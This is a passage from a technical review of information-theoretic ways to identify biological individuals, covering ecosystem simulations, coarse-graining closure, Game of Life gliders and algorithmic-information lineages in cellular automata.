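Liardi and colleagues instead generate many random systems, adjust the noise in each until its total information matches that of the real system, and decompose the information in all of them. They then report where the real system ranks. A synergy rank of 0.9, for example, means the real system has more synergy than 90% of the random systems.

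Liardi and colleagues applied this method to magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had taken ketamine, LSD or psilocybin. Every part of the information was lower than with a placebo, but relative to the random systems, synergy was higher and shared information lower for all three drugs. The drугs' effects under two definitions of the parts were also more strongly correlated with this method (0.69 to 0.79) than after dividing by the total (−0.44 to 0.49). The ranks depend on which random systems the analyst generates, and Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a realistic random brain would look like.

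An analyst can test whether a score reflects real predictive ability by learning the probabilities from one part of the data and using them to predict a held-out part. Probabilities learned from the ten fresh coins would predict new tosses no better than chance, despite the apparent 6.6 bits. The two parts should be separate runs or long blocks of time, because neighbouring readings in a slow process are nearly identical.

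Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training a critic when its score on held-out data peaks, and report its score on the training data at that point. They then repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and extrapolate to unlimited data. They recommend reporting that the estimate has failed if the results do not follow a roughly straight line.

A search for boundaries also needs a correction for the number of candidates. Ten variables allow 1,022 candidates, and if none had any real dependence, about 51 would pass a test at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 1,022 gives a corrected threshold of about 0.00005, but the lowest p-value possible with 999 surrogates is 0.001. Reaching the corrected threshold would take more than 20,000 surrogates for each candidate.

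It is usually better to repeat the entire search on each surrogate record and note the highest score. Comparing the highest score in the real data with these surrogate scores accounts for both the number of candidates and the overlap between them. Before selecting the highest-scoring candidate, the analyst should subtract each candidate's average surrogate score, or bias will favor the largest candidates. The analyst should then re-estimate the selected boundary's score from data not used in the search, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

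## Comparing levels of organization

Even with reliable estimates, the organismal score A* cannot by itself establish whether an ant colony is more of an individual than its workers. The score never falls when a group takes in more members, so the colony always scores at least as high as any worker. It also never rises when an analyst replaces detailed measurements with a summary, because the summary contains no information that the details lack. A record of the colony's total foraging activity therefore never scores higher than a record of what every ant is doing. A fair comparison needs some adjustment for size or detail, and the choice of adjustment can determine the result.

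### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), Hardik Rajpal and colleagues compared single species with groups of up to 15 species. Biologists have long debated whether natural selection acts only on individual organisms or also on groups, and the researchers wanted a measure that did not favour any level in advance.

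They used the Tangled Nature model, a simulation of species that evolve together. Each species has a genome of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible species. About a quarter of the possible interactions between them exist, each with a random strength between −1 and 1. One species can therefore help another that harms it, as prey does for a predator. The fitness of species i is

(33/N) Σ J_ij n_j − N/143

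Here n_j is the population of species j, J_ij is its effect on species i, and N is the total population. The first term is the influence of the other species, weighted by their share of the population. The second represents limited resources. At each step, a randomly chosen organism dies with probability 0.2, and another reproduces with probability 1/(1 + exp(−fitness)). Without interactions, births and deaths would balance at a population of about 198, but species that help one another can exceed this.

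Each digit of an offspring's genome flips with a probability equal to the mutation rate, and a single flip puts the offspring in a different species. At a mutation rate of 0.01, this happens to about one offspring in ten, and at 0.042 to about one in three.

At low mutation rates, a few species settle into a stable community. Eventually a harmful mutant appears, the community collapses, and different species replace it. According to *Directionality measures in evolutionary ecological networks* (2025), later communities tend to last longer, because selection produces more robust and usually more cooperative networks. Higher mutation rates lengthen the periods of upheaval. At a rate of 0.042, the ecosystem spends as much time reorganizing as in stable communities, and above about 0.05 no stable communities form. *The Tangled Nature model as an evolving quasi-species model* (Di Collobiano, Christensen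 and Jensen, 2003) mathematically derives such a threshold, above which the population spreads evenly over all possible genomes.

For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations each. Because the mix of species keeps changing, they estimated probabilities across the runs at each generation, not over time within a run. They drew groups of 1 to 15 species from a list that started with the most populous. They then estimated A* for each group with the Gaussian formula and divided it by the number of species in the group.

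| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.03 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 |

Groups of 3 to 9 species scored higher than single species at rates from 0.005 to just below 0.04. Groups of six lost their advantage near the threshold, where the score of single species peaked. Groups had the same advantage on scores that take the environment into account.

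In a control experiment where all species had the same interaction strength, groups larger than two lost their advantage. In the original model, high-scoring groups of six had strongly unequal interactions, particularly between predators and prey. These inequalities weakened near the threshold.

Rajpal and colleagues conclude that groups of species can act as units of evolution through "persistence selection", in which groups that last replace those that do not, even if they never reproduce. One of them, Henrik Jensen, had already described a different test in *Tangled Nature* (2018). If selection acted only on individuals, information should flow from individuals to the group but not back. Early stable communities mostly showed this bottom-up flow. The two results are compatible, because a group's current state can be a good predictor of its future even if the group has no separate influence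 on its members.

### What the peak depends on

The score peaks at five or six species only because A* is divided by group size, since A* itself cannot fall as a group grows. Rajpal and colleagues describe an information individual as a subsystem that predicts itself better than any of its parts, and less well after any addition. Of the two measures, only the score per species can meet the second condition, but adding a rare species with a small role could lower that score even if the species belonged in the community.

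The sampling may also have favoured groups. The methods section gives a maximum of 100,000 groups of each size, taken in order of population, though the results section gives 10,000. Just 23 species can form more than 100,000 different groups of six, so the sampled groups could consist entirely of common species. There are at most 1,024 single species, so their list could include all the rare ones. If the averages covered the whole lists, single species might have scored lower because many were rare, not because they were alone. Comparing each group with its own members would avoid this problem.

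A third concern is that each run settles on its own community. When an analyst pools the runs, a species' current population helps identify which community its run has reached, and that community predicts the next generation. Part of the score then measures lasting differences between runs, as with the dish that contained two permanent types of cell.

Such differences can even produce a peak. Suppose that each run has a fixed character, which every species' population reflects through fresh random noise at each generation. The noise has four times the variance of the differences between runs. No species affects any other, and within a single run, the present does not help to predict the future at all. For a group of K species, the Gaussian formula gives a score per species of

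[log₂(1 + K/4) − ½ log₂(1 + K/2)] / K

| Species in the group | Score per species across runs | Score within one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.047 | 0 |

A single species provides little information about the run's character. Combining several species averages out the noise, but after the sixth, each new species adds too little information to maintain the average per species. With less noise, the peak would occur in smaller groups. This example shows only that a peak of this kind can appear without any interaction between species, not that the published peak has the same cause.

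The control experiment does not rule out this explanation. Making all interactions equal removes the links between species, but it also removes the mutual support that holds distinct communities together, so the runs no longer differ in the same way. Rajpal and colleagues also do not state in their main text whether all runs used the same interaction strengths, and if the strengths varied, the runs would differ even more. A better test would use only runs that settled into the same community and check whether groups of six still outscored their members.

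Estimation bias is unlikely to explain the result. With 10,000 runs, it adds only about 0.0004 bits per species for a group of six, and it keeps growing with group size instead of peaking. The control is also good evidence that the advantage of larger groups depends on unequal interactions. It is still unclear whether a group of six persists as a unit or whether its members, taken together, indicate which run they are in.

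The researchers also acknowledge that they studied average properties rather than particular species, and that they varied the mutation rate but not the death rate, which relates more directly to environmental conditions. They say that comparing scores between data sets will require better normalization.

### Two criteria for a new level

Bourrat approaches the comparison through evolutionary transitions in individuality, such as the change from single cells to multicellular organisms. Biologists often say that natural selection can act at a level if the entities there vary, differ in fitness and pass on their traits. But they can apply these conditions only after identifying the entities. The Price equation, a standard tool for separating selection within groups from selection between them, has the same limitation, because it works for any grouping, however arbitrary. Bourrat suggests using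 information measures to choose the grouping first.

The illustration is ecological scaffolding, a model in which external conditions, such as a patchy habitat, first hold neighbouring cells together in separate groups. Over many generations, the groups may evolve their own ways of staying together, so that they would survive without the patches. As they do, the cells' causal influence on their surroundings, I(E_n+1; Ŝ_n), should rise.

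The first criterion compares the causal score of the new group, S₂, with that of the old individual, S₁, before the transition:

Â₂ / H(Ŝ₂) ≥ Â₁ / H(Ŝ₁)

Dividing by entropy keeps the larger system from winning merely because it has more possible states.

The second criterion requires Â₂ to vary little when an experimenter changes the group's environment. Suppose a group of cells keeps its state with probability 0.881 in a sheltered patch but takes a random state outside it. Its causal score is 0.473 bits in the patch and zero outside. If the experimenter sets the two environments equally often, the variance is 0.056. A group that no longer needs the patch to keep its state would score 0.473 bits in both environments, so the variance would be zero.

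Together, the criteria distinguish a group that holds itself together from one that its surroundings hold together, but they do less well at excluding arbitrary groups. After dividing by entropy, two unrelated own-memory units have the same score as a single one, which is enough to satisfy the first criterion. Changing the environment affects neither unit, so the pair also satisfies the second. By this standard, any two healthy organisms would form a new individual. Bourrat calls the first criterion only a test of potential individuality, and intends both criteria for groups that a scaffold has already brought together.

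The second criterion also measures only how much influence a group has on its future, so it can miss a change in what that influence is. In the stay-or-switch setting, changing the environment reverses the system's behaviour, but the causal score stays at 0.473 bits, so its variance across environments is zero. An analyst should therefore also check whether the same present state leads to the same future in each environment.

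Both criteria would be easy to apply to the Tangled Nature model. An experimenter could set the populations of six species and follow the effects, then repeat this with different populations for all the other species.

### Individuals as coarse-grainings

An earlier paper, *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (Bourrat, 2023), explains what it would mean for a group to count as an individual. It argues that a higher-level individual is a summary of what its parts are doing, and that the summary is good if it still gives accurate predictions.

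An analyst can predict the group's future in two ways. The first, which Bourrat calls the truthful prediction, is to follow every part to a later time and then summarize the result. The second, the projected prediction, is to summarize the parts now and work out the future from that summary alone. The difference between the two predictions is the error that comes from treating the group as one thing. If the error is below a threshold that suits the purpose, the analyst can treat the group as an individual.

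For example, if three neighbouring cells are swimming in directions of 200°, 220° and 240°, their average direction is 220°. This is at most 20° from any of them, so one arrow describes all three fairly well. If the directions are instead 80°, 240° and 350°, their average on a circle is 355°, which is up to 115° from the actual directions, so a single arrow predicts almost nothing about where the cells will be.

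Agreement on one trait is not enough, because the first three cells may simply be swimming towards the same food and might scatter if a light came on. Bourrat therefore requires the same grouping to work for many traits and in different environments. The best grouping may also change with the timescale.

Following every part would never give a worse prediction than using the summary, so this account needs a reason to use the summary. Bourrat's reason is that it takes less computation. If predicting one entity for one step takes one operation, a computer that can perform 100 operations can follow ten cells for 10 steps or two groups for 50. A model of lichens by Libby and colleagues, which Bourrat takes as one starting point, likewise shows that a coarser description of the fungi and algae can be useful when computing power is limited. Measurement can also be a constraint. In experiments on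 the early evolution of multicellularity, researchers usually measure bacterial colonies because measuring every cell would take too long.

This also changes how one understands fitness. One group might produce eight cells that form two new groups, while another produces six cells that form three. The first group is fitter if one counts cells, and the second if one counts groups. Some philosophers have taken this to mean that fitness at the two levels becomes independent during a transition. Bourrat argues that the two remain connected, but that biologists can no longer practically trace the connection. They then have to treat the group as a thing in its own right, which gives it a status Bourrat calls "quasi-ontological".

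For a given grouping, set of traits and timescale, the prediction error depends only on how the parts behave. How much error to tolerate, however, depends on the resources available for measurement and computation. An obvious objection is that a faster computer or a cheaper microscope should not change whether something counts as an organism or a collection of cells, though Bourrat's account is openly pragmatic and can accept some dependence on the observer. Researchers comparing levels should therefore report the errors and leave the threshold to the reader.

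### Testing whether a level is self-contained

If the truthful and projected predictions always agree exactly, the higher level can be predicted without the details below it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) expresses this condition in category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the transformations between them. According to the paper, agreement over one step extends to any number of steps if combining steps works the same way at both levels.

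Ay, Bertschinger, Olbrich and Jost, who had worked on closure between a system and its environment, later studied this kind of closure with Oliver Pfante. Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) start from the idea that a level of a complex system is one that people can describe in its own terms, and compare four ways to make this precise. In information terms, if X is the detailed state and Z is the summary, one can measure how much the details add to the summary's prediction of itself:

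I(Z_n+1; X_n | Z_n)

This "leak" has the same form as nC, with microscopic detail in place of the environment. If it is zero, the level is closed.

In *Closure Measures and the Tent Map*, Pfante, Olbrich and colleagues (2013) tested such measures on a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is at most ½, and otherwise subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. The summary records only whether the number is above or below a chosen cut. They found that the measures have a minimum when the cut is at ⅔.

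If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cut is at ⅔, a number above the cut always goes below it, and a number below the cut is equally likely to end up on either side. Numbers are below the cut two-thirds of the time, so the leak is 0.667 bits.

| Cut | Leak from the detailed state | A* of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.925 | 0.046 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
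| 0.7 | 0.690 | 0.192 |
| 0.9 | 0.453 | 0.016 |

The minimum at ⅔ is only local. The leak is smaller at 0.9 because the summary has the same value 90% of the time, which leaves little to predict. A* is highest at ⅔, so the two scores together identify the best of these cuts, while minimizing the leak alone would select a summary that hardly ever changes.

With the cut at 0.5, the sequence of summaries looks like fair coin tosses. The record seems complete because earlier summaries add nothing to the latest one when predicting the next. However, the exact number would determine the next summary, so an analyst who has only the higher-level record cannot measure the leak. *Closure measures for coarse-graining of the tent map* (2014), the published version, also includes a memoryless sequence that comes from a cut without the corresponding property at the detailed level.

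### Levels that work like software

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares closed levels with computer programs. When a script adds two variables, the result depends on their values and not on the state of individual electrons in the transistors.

One of their examples is a gas of molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, the simulation picks a molecule at random and, with a fixed probability, moves it to the other chamber. The number of molecules in the left chamber is a closed level, because an observer needs only the present number to predict the next one, not which molecules they are. A record of which chamber holds more molecules would not be closed, because the chance of a change depends on the exact number. With 40 molecules, the left chamber can lose its majority at the next step if it holds 21, but not if it holds 35.

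Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. A level is causally closed if all the differences in the detailed past that matter for the summary's future are the same ones an observer could find from the summary's own past. They prove that this condition is equivalent to informational closure between levels. In the gas, setting the number of molecules on the left gives an experimenter as much control over future numbers as setting the position of every molecule. This result applies to interventions only if the detailed record includes everything relevant, because closure concerns only prediction when a hidden variable drives the system.

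A system can have several closed levels, one inside another. For example, suppose a walker moves at random through a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, usually staying within a community and occasionally moving to another. An observer can predict the walker's next community from its present one without knowing which node it is on. The observer can also predict the size of the next community from the size of the present one without knowing which community the walker is in. This approach allows nested levels, unlike the rule that keeps only the set with the highest Φ.

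However, closure alone is too easy to achieve. A constant summary is closed, and so is a series of independent coin tosses, because no further detail helps predict either. If a system contains two identical copies of a process, each copy counts as a separate closed level.

To remove these cases, Rosas and colleagues find the smallest set of internal states needed to predict each level as well as its full past does. Constants and coin tosses need only one state, so they count as trivial. Identical copies need the same set of states, so they count as one computation. Two cellular automata illustrate the difference between trivial and nontrivial levels. Under rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbors. Every cell contributes to three new values, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes. This property, called parity,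 carries 1 bit of information into the future if odd and even starting patterns are equally common. Under rule 60, parity is always even after the first step, so it carries no information.

Finding closed levels also requires a large search. A system with five states has 52 possible coarse-grainings, and one with ten has 115,975. Rosas and colleagues show that existing algorithms for simplifying Markov chains can help when applied to the predictive states rather than the raw measurements.

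*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) proposes an explanation for why closed levels exist. If swapping certain parts leaves a system's rules unchanged, a summary that ignores those swaps is closed. The gas is a simple case, because exchanging two molecules does not affect how the numbers change. Each smaller set of symmetries gives a more detailed closed level.

Rosas tested this on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, with 400 neurons arranged in a square. The network stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries based on these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random summaries of the same size did. One such summary records how well the network's pattern matches each letter in any orientation. Random summaries are a weak comparison because almost any sensible summary should beat them. Exact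 symmetries are also unlikely in living things. Two worker ants of the same age and caste may be nearly interchangeable, but an analyst would still have to measure the leak that their differences cause.

### From closed levels to individuals

A closed level is not necessarily an individual, because these tests show whether a description is self-contained, not whether it describes a separate thing. The current number of molecules in a chamber predicts the future number as well as possible, but few people would call the gas an organism. The parity of a cellular automaton is a property of the whole pattern, so it does not divide the cells into a system and an environment.

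To use closure in comparing a colony with its workers, an analyst would have to include the surroundings as well as the details:

I(Z_n+1; X_n, E_n | Z_n)

Here Z summarizes the colony, X describes every worker, and E is everything outside the colony. The analyst would then calculate nC for each worker, counting the other workers as part of its environment. If nC is close to zero for the colony and high for the workers, the colony is more self-contained than its members. Like the earlier search for expansions that lower nC, this test favours the exchanging pair over its units but gives no reason to join two unrelated units. The colony's summary must also have a substantial A*, because otherwise a constant summary would pass the test.

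Few studies seem to have applied such measures to real colonies and tissues. Rajpal, Rosas, Pfante and their colleagues all used simulations or mathematical models, and Rajpal and colleagues say more work is needed to apply their methods to real data. The closest examples in living systems are the *Tetrahymena* experiment, which scored single cells but not groups, and the division of brain networks into nested cores, which used connection strengths instead of self-prediction.

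The data requirements are a major obstacle to comparing levels. A comparison needs measurements of the group and its members at the same moments, but biologists who study groups often measure only the group. It also needs many copies of the system or a long, stable record. With 100 replicate ecosystems instead of 10,000, the upward bias of the Gaussian estimate would be about 0.04 bits per species for groups of six and 0.007 bits for single species. Groups could therefore score higher than single species even if no population helped to predict the next generation.

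## Following an individual through movement, copying and replacement

Analysts normally compute the scores by reading a system's present and next states from the same variables. But organisms move, replace their molecules, divide and sometimes merge, so the same set of variables rarely continues to describe them.

In the ring of ten units that each copy a neighbour, every value moves around the ring unchanged, but each unit's organismal score is zero because its next value always comes from its neighbour. A window that moved one place per step, along with the values, would score 1 bit.

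The definition of mutual information allows such a window. Krakauer and colleagues even extend the idea to a parent and its offspring, which are different bodies. But their theory lacks a rule for finding the individual at the next step, so an analyst could pick whichever variables happened to match and call them the same individual.

### Gliders

Researchers often study this problem with gliders in the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. A glider has five "on" cells in a 3×3 block. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, although no cell has moved.

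*Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes gliders as transferring information, and oscillators, which repeat in place, as storing it. A score computed on a fixed set of cells detects storage, so it works much better for oscillators than for gliders.

Randall Beer has analysed gliders as individuals since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela use "autopoiesis" to mean a network of processes that produces the parts that keep it going. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that gliders meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions, closure and having a boundary. So do a block of four cells that never changes and a line of three that flips back and forth, which suggests that the conditions are not very demanding in the Game of Life.

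In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer checked all 512 possible 3×3 patterns and found 16 that behave as gliders, four for each direction of travel. Beer counts the "off" cells next to the pattern as part of the glider, because it keeps its form only if they are off. Another 24 cells surround these and can be on or off in about 16.8 million combinations. More than 99.5% of the combinations destroy the glider. The rest leave a glider, sometimes heading in a different direction.

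If all 16 forms are equally common and nothing disturbs the gliders, a window that followed each glider would carry 4 bits from one step to the next. But the gliders move in four directions, so no fixed schedule of window positions can follow them all.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) describes the glider as a network of 352 processes, each of which turns a cell on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. All but 32 help to sustain the network. The cells essential to the glider's survival change from one transition to the next, and some of them are in its environment.

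### Patterns across space and time

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani divide the problem into three parts in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*. The first is metabolism. The particles that make up a bacterium eventually scatter into its surroundings, so tracking them does not track the bacterium. The second is movement. Tracking a region of space instead fails when the bacterium leaves that region. The third is what they call counterfactual variation. If the world had started differently, the same variables might have belonged to a different organism or to none.

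Their solution is to treat the individual's whole history as one pattern, made up of particular values in particular places at particular times. They measure how strongly the pattern holds together by comparing its probability with the probabilities of its parts:

log₂ [P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part)]

A pattern is integrated if this quantity is positive for every way of dividing it into parts. For the own-memory unit, the pattern "+1, then +1" has probability 0.44 and its two halves have probability 0.5 each, which gives 0.82 bits. The pattern "+1, then −1" gives −2.07 bits. The organismal score is the average over all patterns, weighted by frequency, which is 0.473 bits. Because A* averages over everything a fixed set of variables might do, it has to use the same variables in every run. Scoring patterns separately removes this restriction.

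Biehl and his co-authors expect living things to hold together in space unusually well. Half a rock is still a rock and is common, but half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one.

They ran very small tests on a 4×4 Game of Life grid with joined edges, made every starting state equally likely, and looked only at steps 8 to 10. They calculated only the division into single cells, which can rule integration out but cannot establish it. The empty grid scored 4.9, and the most structured histories scored up to 85.4. In one run with a moving pattern, they chose 14 of the 16 cells at each step to maximize the score, and the best choice changed from step to step. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the score for the original choice of cells fell from 54.4 to 39.8. Shifting the chosen cells as well restored the score.

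The restored score follows from the symmetry of the grid. A pattern that covers 14 of the 16 cells is also closer to a whole world than to an individual. Biehl and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They could not use a larger grid because the number of states grows too quickly, from 65,536 for a 4×4 grid to about 18 billion billion for an 8×8 grid.

Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), gives examples of fully integrated patterns that pass from one variable to another. But patterns that covered several variables scored much lower than those that stayed on one, so a search for the highest score would still favour patterns that don't move.

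*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines when such a pattern acts. A pattern acts at a given step if a different individual could have occupied the same cells, in the same surroundings, and gone on to a different next state. The next states can differ in the values of the cells or in which cells the individual occupies. A measure with fixed variables can represent only differences in value, so it cannot describe an organism's choice between going left and going right as a choice about where the organism will be. But the definition assumes that the individuals have already been identified, so it does not solve the original problem of finding them.

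### Lineages and the threshold k

Konstantin Doubrovinski's *Individuality from information and intervention* (November 2026) follows individuals in deterministic cellular automata through movement, division and merger without averaging over many histories. Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the theorems and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction.

It replaces entropy with algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program of about a million bits. Unlike entropy, which applies to a set of possibilities, algorithmic information applies to a single object.

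An individual's history is a sequence of regions of any shape, one per time step, in which each region has to depend on the one before. The size of a step is the length of the program needed to compute the new region's content from the old one's, or the old from the new, whichever is longer. No step can be larger than a threshold k. The content can therefore change completely over time, as long as it changes gradually. With k at 1,000 bits, a pattern of a million random bits would take about a thousand steps to disappear.

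Gradual change is not enough to define an individual. If the starting pattern is simple, a short program can recompute the entire world at every step, so every region is cheap to derive from the one before. A window drifting through empty space would qualify. Doubrovinski therefore adds a test by intervention. Someone replaces the whole content of a region, reruns the automaton, and looks at a later region:

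- The first region **transmits** to the later one if, for at least three-quarters of all possible replacements, k extra bits are enough to work out the replacement from what the later region then contains. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region.
- The first region is **separated** from the later one if, for at least three-quarters of replacements, the later region contains no more than k bits of information about the replacement.

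A lineage is a sequence of regions that changes by at most k bits per step and in which every region transmits information to all later ones. If a change in one lineage can reach another, directly or through others, the two belong to the same individual. This gives a family tree in which a branch is a division and a join is a merger. Lineages that separate and later exchange information, as bacteria do when they swap genes, form a loop.

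### The ship of Theseus

In an old puzzle, a crew replaces a ship's planks one at a time, and someone stores the old planks and later builds a second ship from them. People have long disagreed about which ship is the original.

Doubrovinski treats the ship of Theseus as a case of division. At first, a change to any part of the ship affects both later ships, one through the hull and the other through the planks, so there is one individual. Once the old planks are in storage, a mark carved on them alters only the reassembled ship, and a mark carved on the hull alters only the repaired ship, so there are two individuals. Each value of k gives a definite date for the split, and the family tree contains no further fact about which ship is the original.

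This answer depends on how the crew makes the new planks. If they copy each old plank exactly, including its scratches, a mark on the original ship survives in the repaired one. If they cut standard planks from a drawing, these marks all eventually disappear. The repaired ship then fails the transmission test at any low threshold, and only the reassembled ship continues the original's lineage. That result is reasonable, but it means gradual replacement alone does not preserve an individual. A body that renews its cells passes the test only if the new cells carry forward the condition of the old ones.

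### Exact copies

Two exact copies of an object have the same content, so a very short program can produce either from the other. No measure of their content can show that there are two individuals. The same problem arises with running copies of an AI model. Doubrovinski distinguishes the copies by the fact that altering one affects its own future but not the other's.

The paper proves that observation cannot replace this test. Suppose that every cell in a row holds two bits, that two distant stretches of the row have identical first bits, and that all the second bits are zero. In one world, nothing ever changes. In the other, the second bits all move one cell to the right at each step, but because they are all zero, the two worlds produce identical records. If someone sets the second bits in the left-hand stretch to a new pattern, the pattern eventually reaches the right-hand stretch in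 the second world but never does in the first.

The analyst also has to measure how much information arrives, as Ay and Polani's information flow does, because a record of which interventions make a difference is not enough. In another pair of worlds, a pattern travels to the right, and each of its cells holds several bits. One world carries all the bits along, while the other keeps only whether the number of 1s in each cell is odd or even. Changing any one bit makes a difference downstream in both worlds, but only the first preserves all the information.

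### One square becomes four

The main theorem concerns a rule usually attributed to the physicist Edward Fredkin. Each cell on a square grid becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A single 1 turns into four after one step, one on each side of the starting point. After the second step, only four cells are 1, each two cells from the starting point, because every other cell has an even number of neighbours that were 1. A square pattern of side q becomes four exact copies after n steps if n is a power of two and at least q. The copies are n cells above, below, left and right of the original position.

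At other times the copies are scrambled, but the information is still there. The outermost column of the right-hand region is always an exact copy of the original's outermost column. The next column mixes the corresponding original column with the original column outside it. That outer column is already known, so someone can decode the square from the outside in.

The four regions move outwards at one cell per step, the fastest that any influence can spread. After q steps, a change made in one region can no longer reach any other. Doubrovinski therefore proves that the square has become four separated individuals by step q, for every threshold from a fixed constant up to q² minus another constant. The upper limit arises because the square contains q² bits. If the threshold were higher, the program could contain the whole replacement, and every region would appear to transmit to every other.

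Doubrovinski measures degrees of individuality by the range of thresholds over which a split survives. For a square of side 100, the range is close to 10,000 bits. The two constants depend on the programming language, and the paper does not calculate them, so the theorem provides little information about small patterns. A 3×3 block contains only 9 bits, which is probably less than the constants.

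The count of four also starts from four regions specified in advance. When the regions must instead be found using the definitions, the paper proves that each descendant overlaps exactly one of the four at steps that are large enough powers of two. It only conjectures that there are still four individuals at the steps in between. Computer checks on a 4×4 square show why this is hard to prove. There are usually four 4×4 regions that determine the original, but there are sixteen at steps 12 and 20.

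### Patchwork descendants

Without further conditions, many other regions would count as descendants. For example, one region could combine the two outer columns of the right-hand copy of a 4×4 square with the two outer columns of the left-hand copy. These 16 cells are easy to locate, match the size of the original and determine it completely, so by size and information they are as good a descendant as any of the four real ones. Yet they consist of halves of two individuals that cannot affect each other.

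Doubrovinski excludes them by requiring a descendant to be connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two parts that have no direct influence on each other within one step. A descendant must also be close to the smallest possible size, which rules out very large regions that happen to contain a real descendant and patchworks whose halves are joined by a long strip of cells.

Connection here means influence rather than touch, so ants that exchange signals could in principle form one region. But the parts must be connected within a single time step. A colony whose foragers exchange no signals with the rest for an hour would count as several regions if the analyst took a reading every minute, but might count as one with a reading every day. Krakauer and colleagues wanted their theory to include individuals with scattered parts, and the time step would matter even more for identifying these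 individuals than it does for the original scores.

### Why this rule has no preferred scale

Any square can serve as the starting region, so the theorem does not show that a particular square was an individual in the first place. It even holds for an empty square, because the test depends on what would happen to any content someone put there.

Doubrovinski considers every starting region at once, which gives a nested set of regions, and then looks for preferred sizes. A region is autonomous if changes inside it reach a later region in full while changes in a surrounding collar leave at most k bits in that later region. A size is preferred if regions of that size remain autonomous for long periods and over a wide range of thresholds k.

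Under Fredkin's rule, a change to the cells has the same effect whatever they contained before and wherever they are on the grid. The test therefore gives the same result for all regions of a given shape, whether they hold a complicated pattern or are empty. For a 4×4 square with a collar one cell wide, nothing leaks in at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but 12 bits leak in at steps 5, 7 and 9, so the square is autonomous at some steps and not at others.

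A rule with real individuals would need them to be bounded by membranes. Replacing a region's content at random almost always breaks a membrane made of ordinary cells. But if the membrane is a permanent feature of the rule, it already marks off the individuals, so measuring information adds nothing. Doubrovinski concludes that the membrane has to be an ordinary pattern that repairs itself after damage, and lists constructing such a rule as an open problem.

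Repair also conflicts with the definition of a lineage, much as it did with the causal score Â. If a region can repair any of 1,024 kinds of damage, we cannot tell from its later content which kind occurred, and specifying the kind takes 10 bits. An individual that can repair more kinds of damage therefore counts as a lineage only at a higher threshold.

The family tree does not show how copies come about, either. Fredkin's rule copies every pattern, so the original square has four descendants because of the rule, not because of anything specific to the square. Doubrovinski's companion paper, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), proposes testing for real self-reproduction by looking for a code and a machine inside the object. Offspring inherit changes to the code but not changes to the machine, because their machine is built afresh from the code.

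### The comparison with Krakauer and colleagues

Doubrovinski lists seven conditions for a theory of individuality and compares several approaches on them in a table. Doubrovinski marks the theory of Krakauer and colleagues as failing on gradual replacement and on division and merger, because its candidates are fixed sets of variables, and leaves open whether it can tell copies apart. The paper describes these entries as provisional readings and says the table is not a ranking, since the approaches have different aims. Doubrovinski also designed the new definitions to meet these conditions.

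Unlike Doubrovinski, Biehl and colleagues take the 2014 preprint's algorithm to choose the system's variables afresh at each time step, so they credit the preprint with solving the problems of metabolism and movement. The preprint's formulas support Doubrovinski's reading, because Krakauer and colleagues add the same variables at both steps when they enlarge a system. An extension to moving systems would be easy to write down, but it would need something like Doubrovinski's limit on the program that locates the next region. Without such a limit, the analyst could again choose whichever region fitted.

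### What it would take to use these methods

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every object. Compression gives an upper limit, but a shorter program might still exist. Part of the definition avoids this problem, because the intervention tests reduce to counting how many replacements lead to the same later content. But the number of possible contents grows quickly with the size of the region, from 65,536 for 16 binary cells to about 10³⁰ for 100. The proofs for Fredkin's rule rely on its unusually simple algebra. The tests also assume that someone can rerun the world exactly with one region replaced, which is possible only in a deterministic simulation.

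Van der Wijngaart's method for finding hereditary structures is closer to a practical procedure. It too distinguishes identical structures by their causal ancestry. Van der Wijngaart tried it on a simulator in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Without the simulator's labels for organisms and parentage, the method correctly reconstructed all 706 organisms in one run, but it relied on rules, supplied beforehand, for recognizing a birth and a lifetime.

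Van der Wijngaart then held the method fixed and applied it to 40 new runs. It found a candidate hereditary family in all 39 runs that produced offspring. Van der Wijngaart also swapped one program for another at birth, and the time until the organism first divided matched the inserted program in 96.2% of 30,422 cases. The preregistered test still failed overall because two runs did not pass, which Van der Wijngaart attributes to how the test defined the correct answer. The runs also do not show whether the method would reject structures that carry no heredity, as a method for following individuals must.

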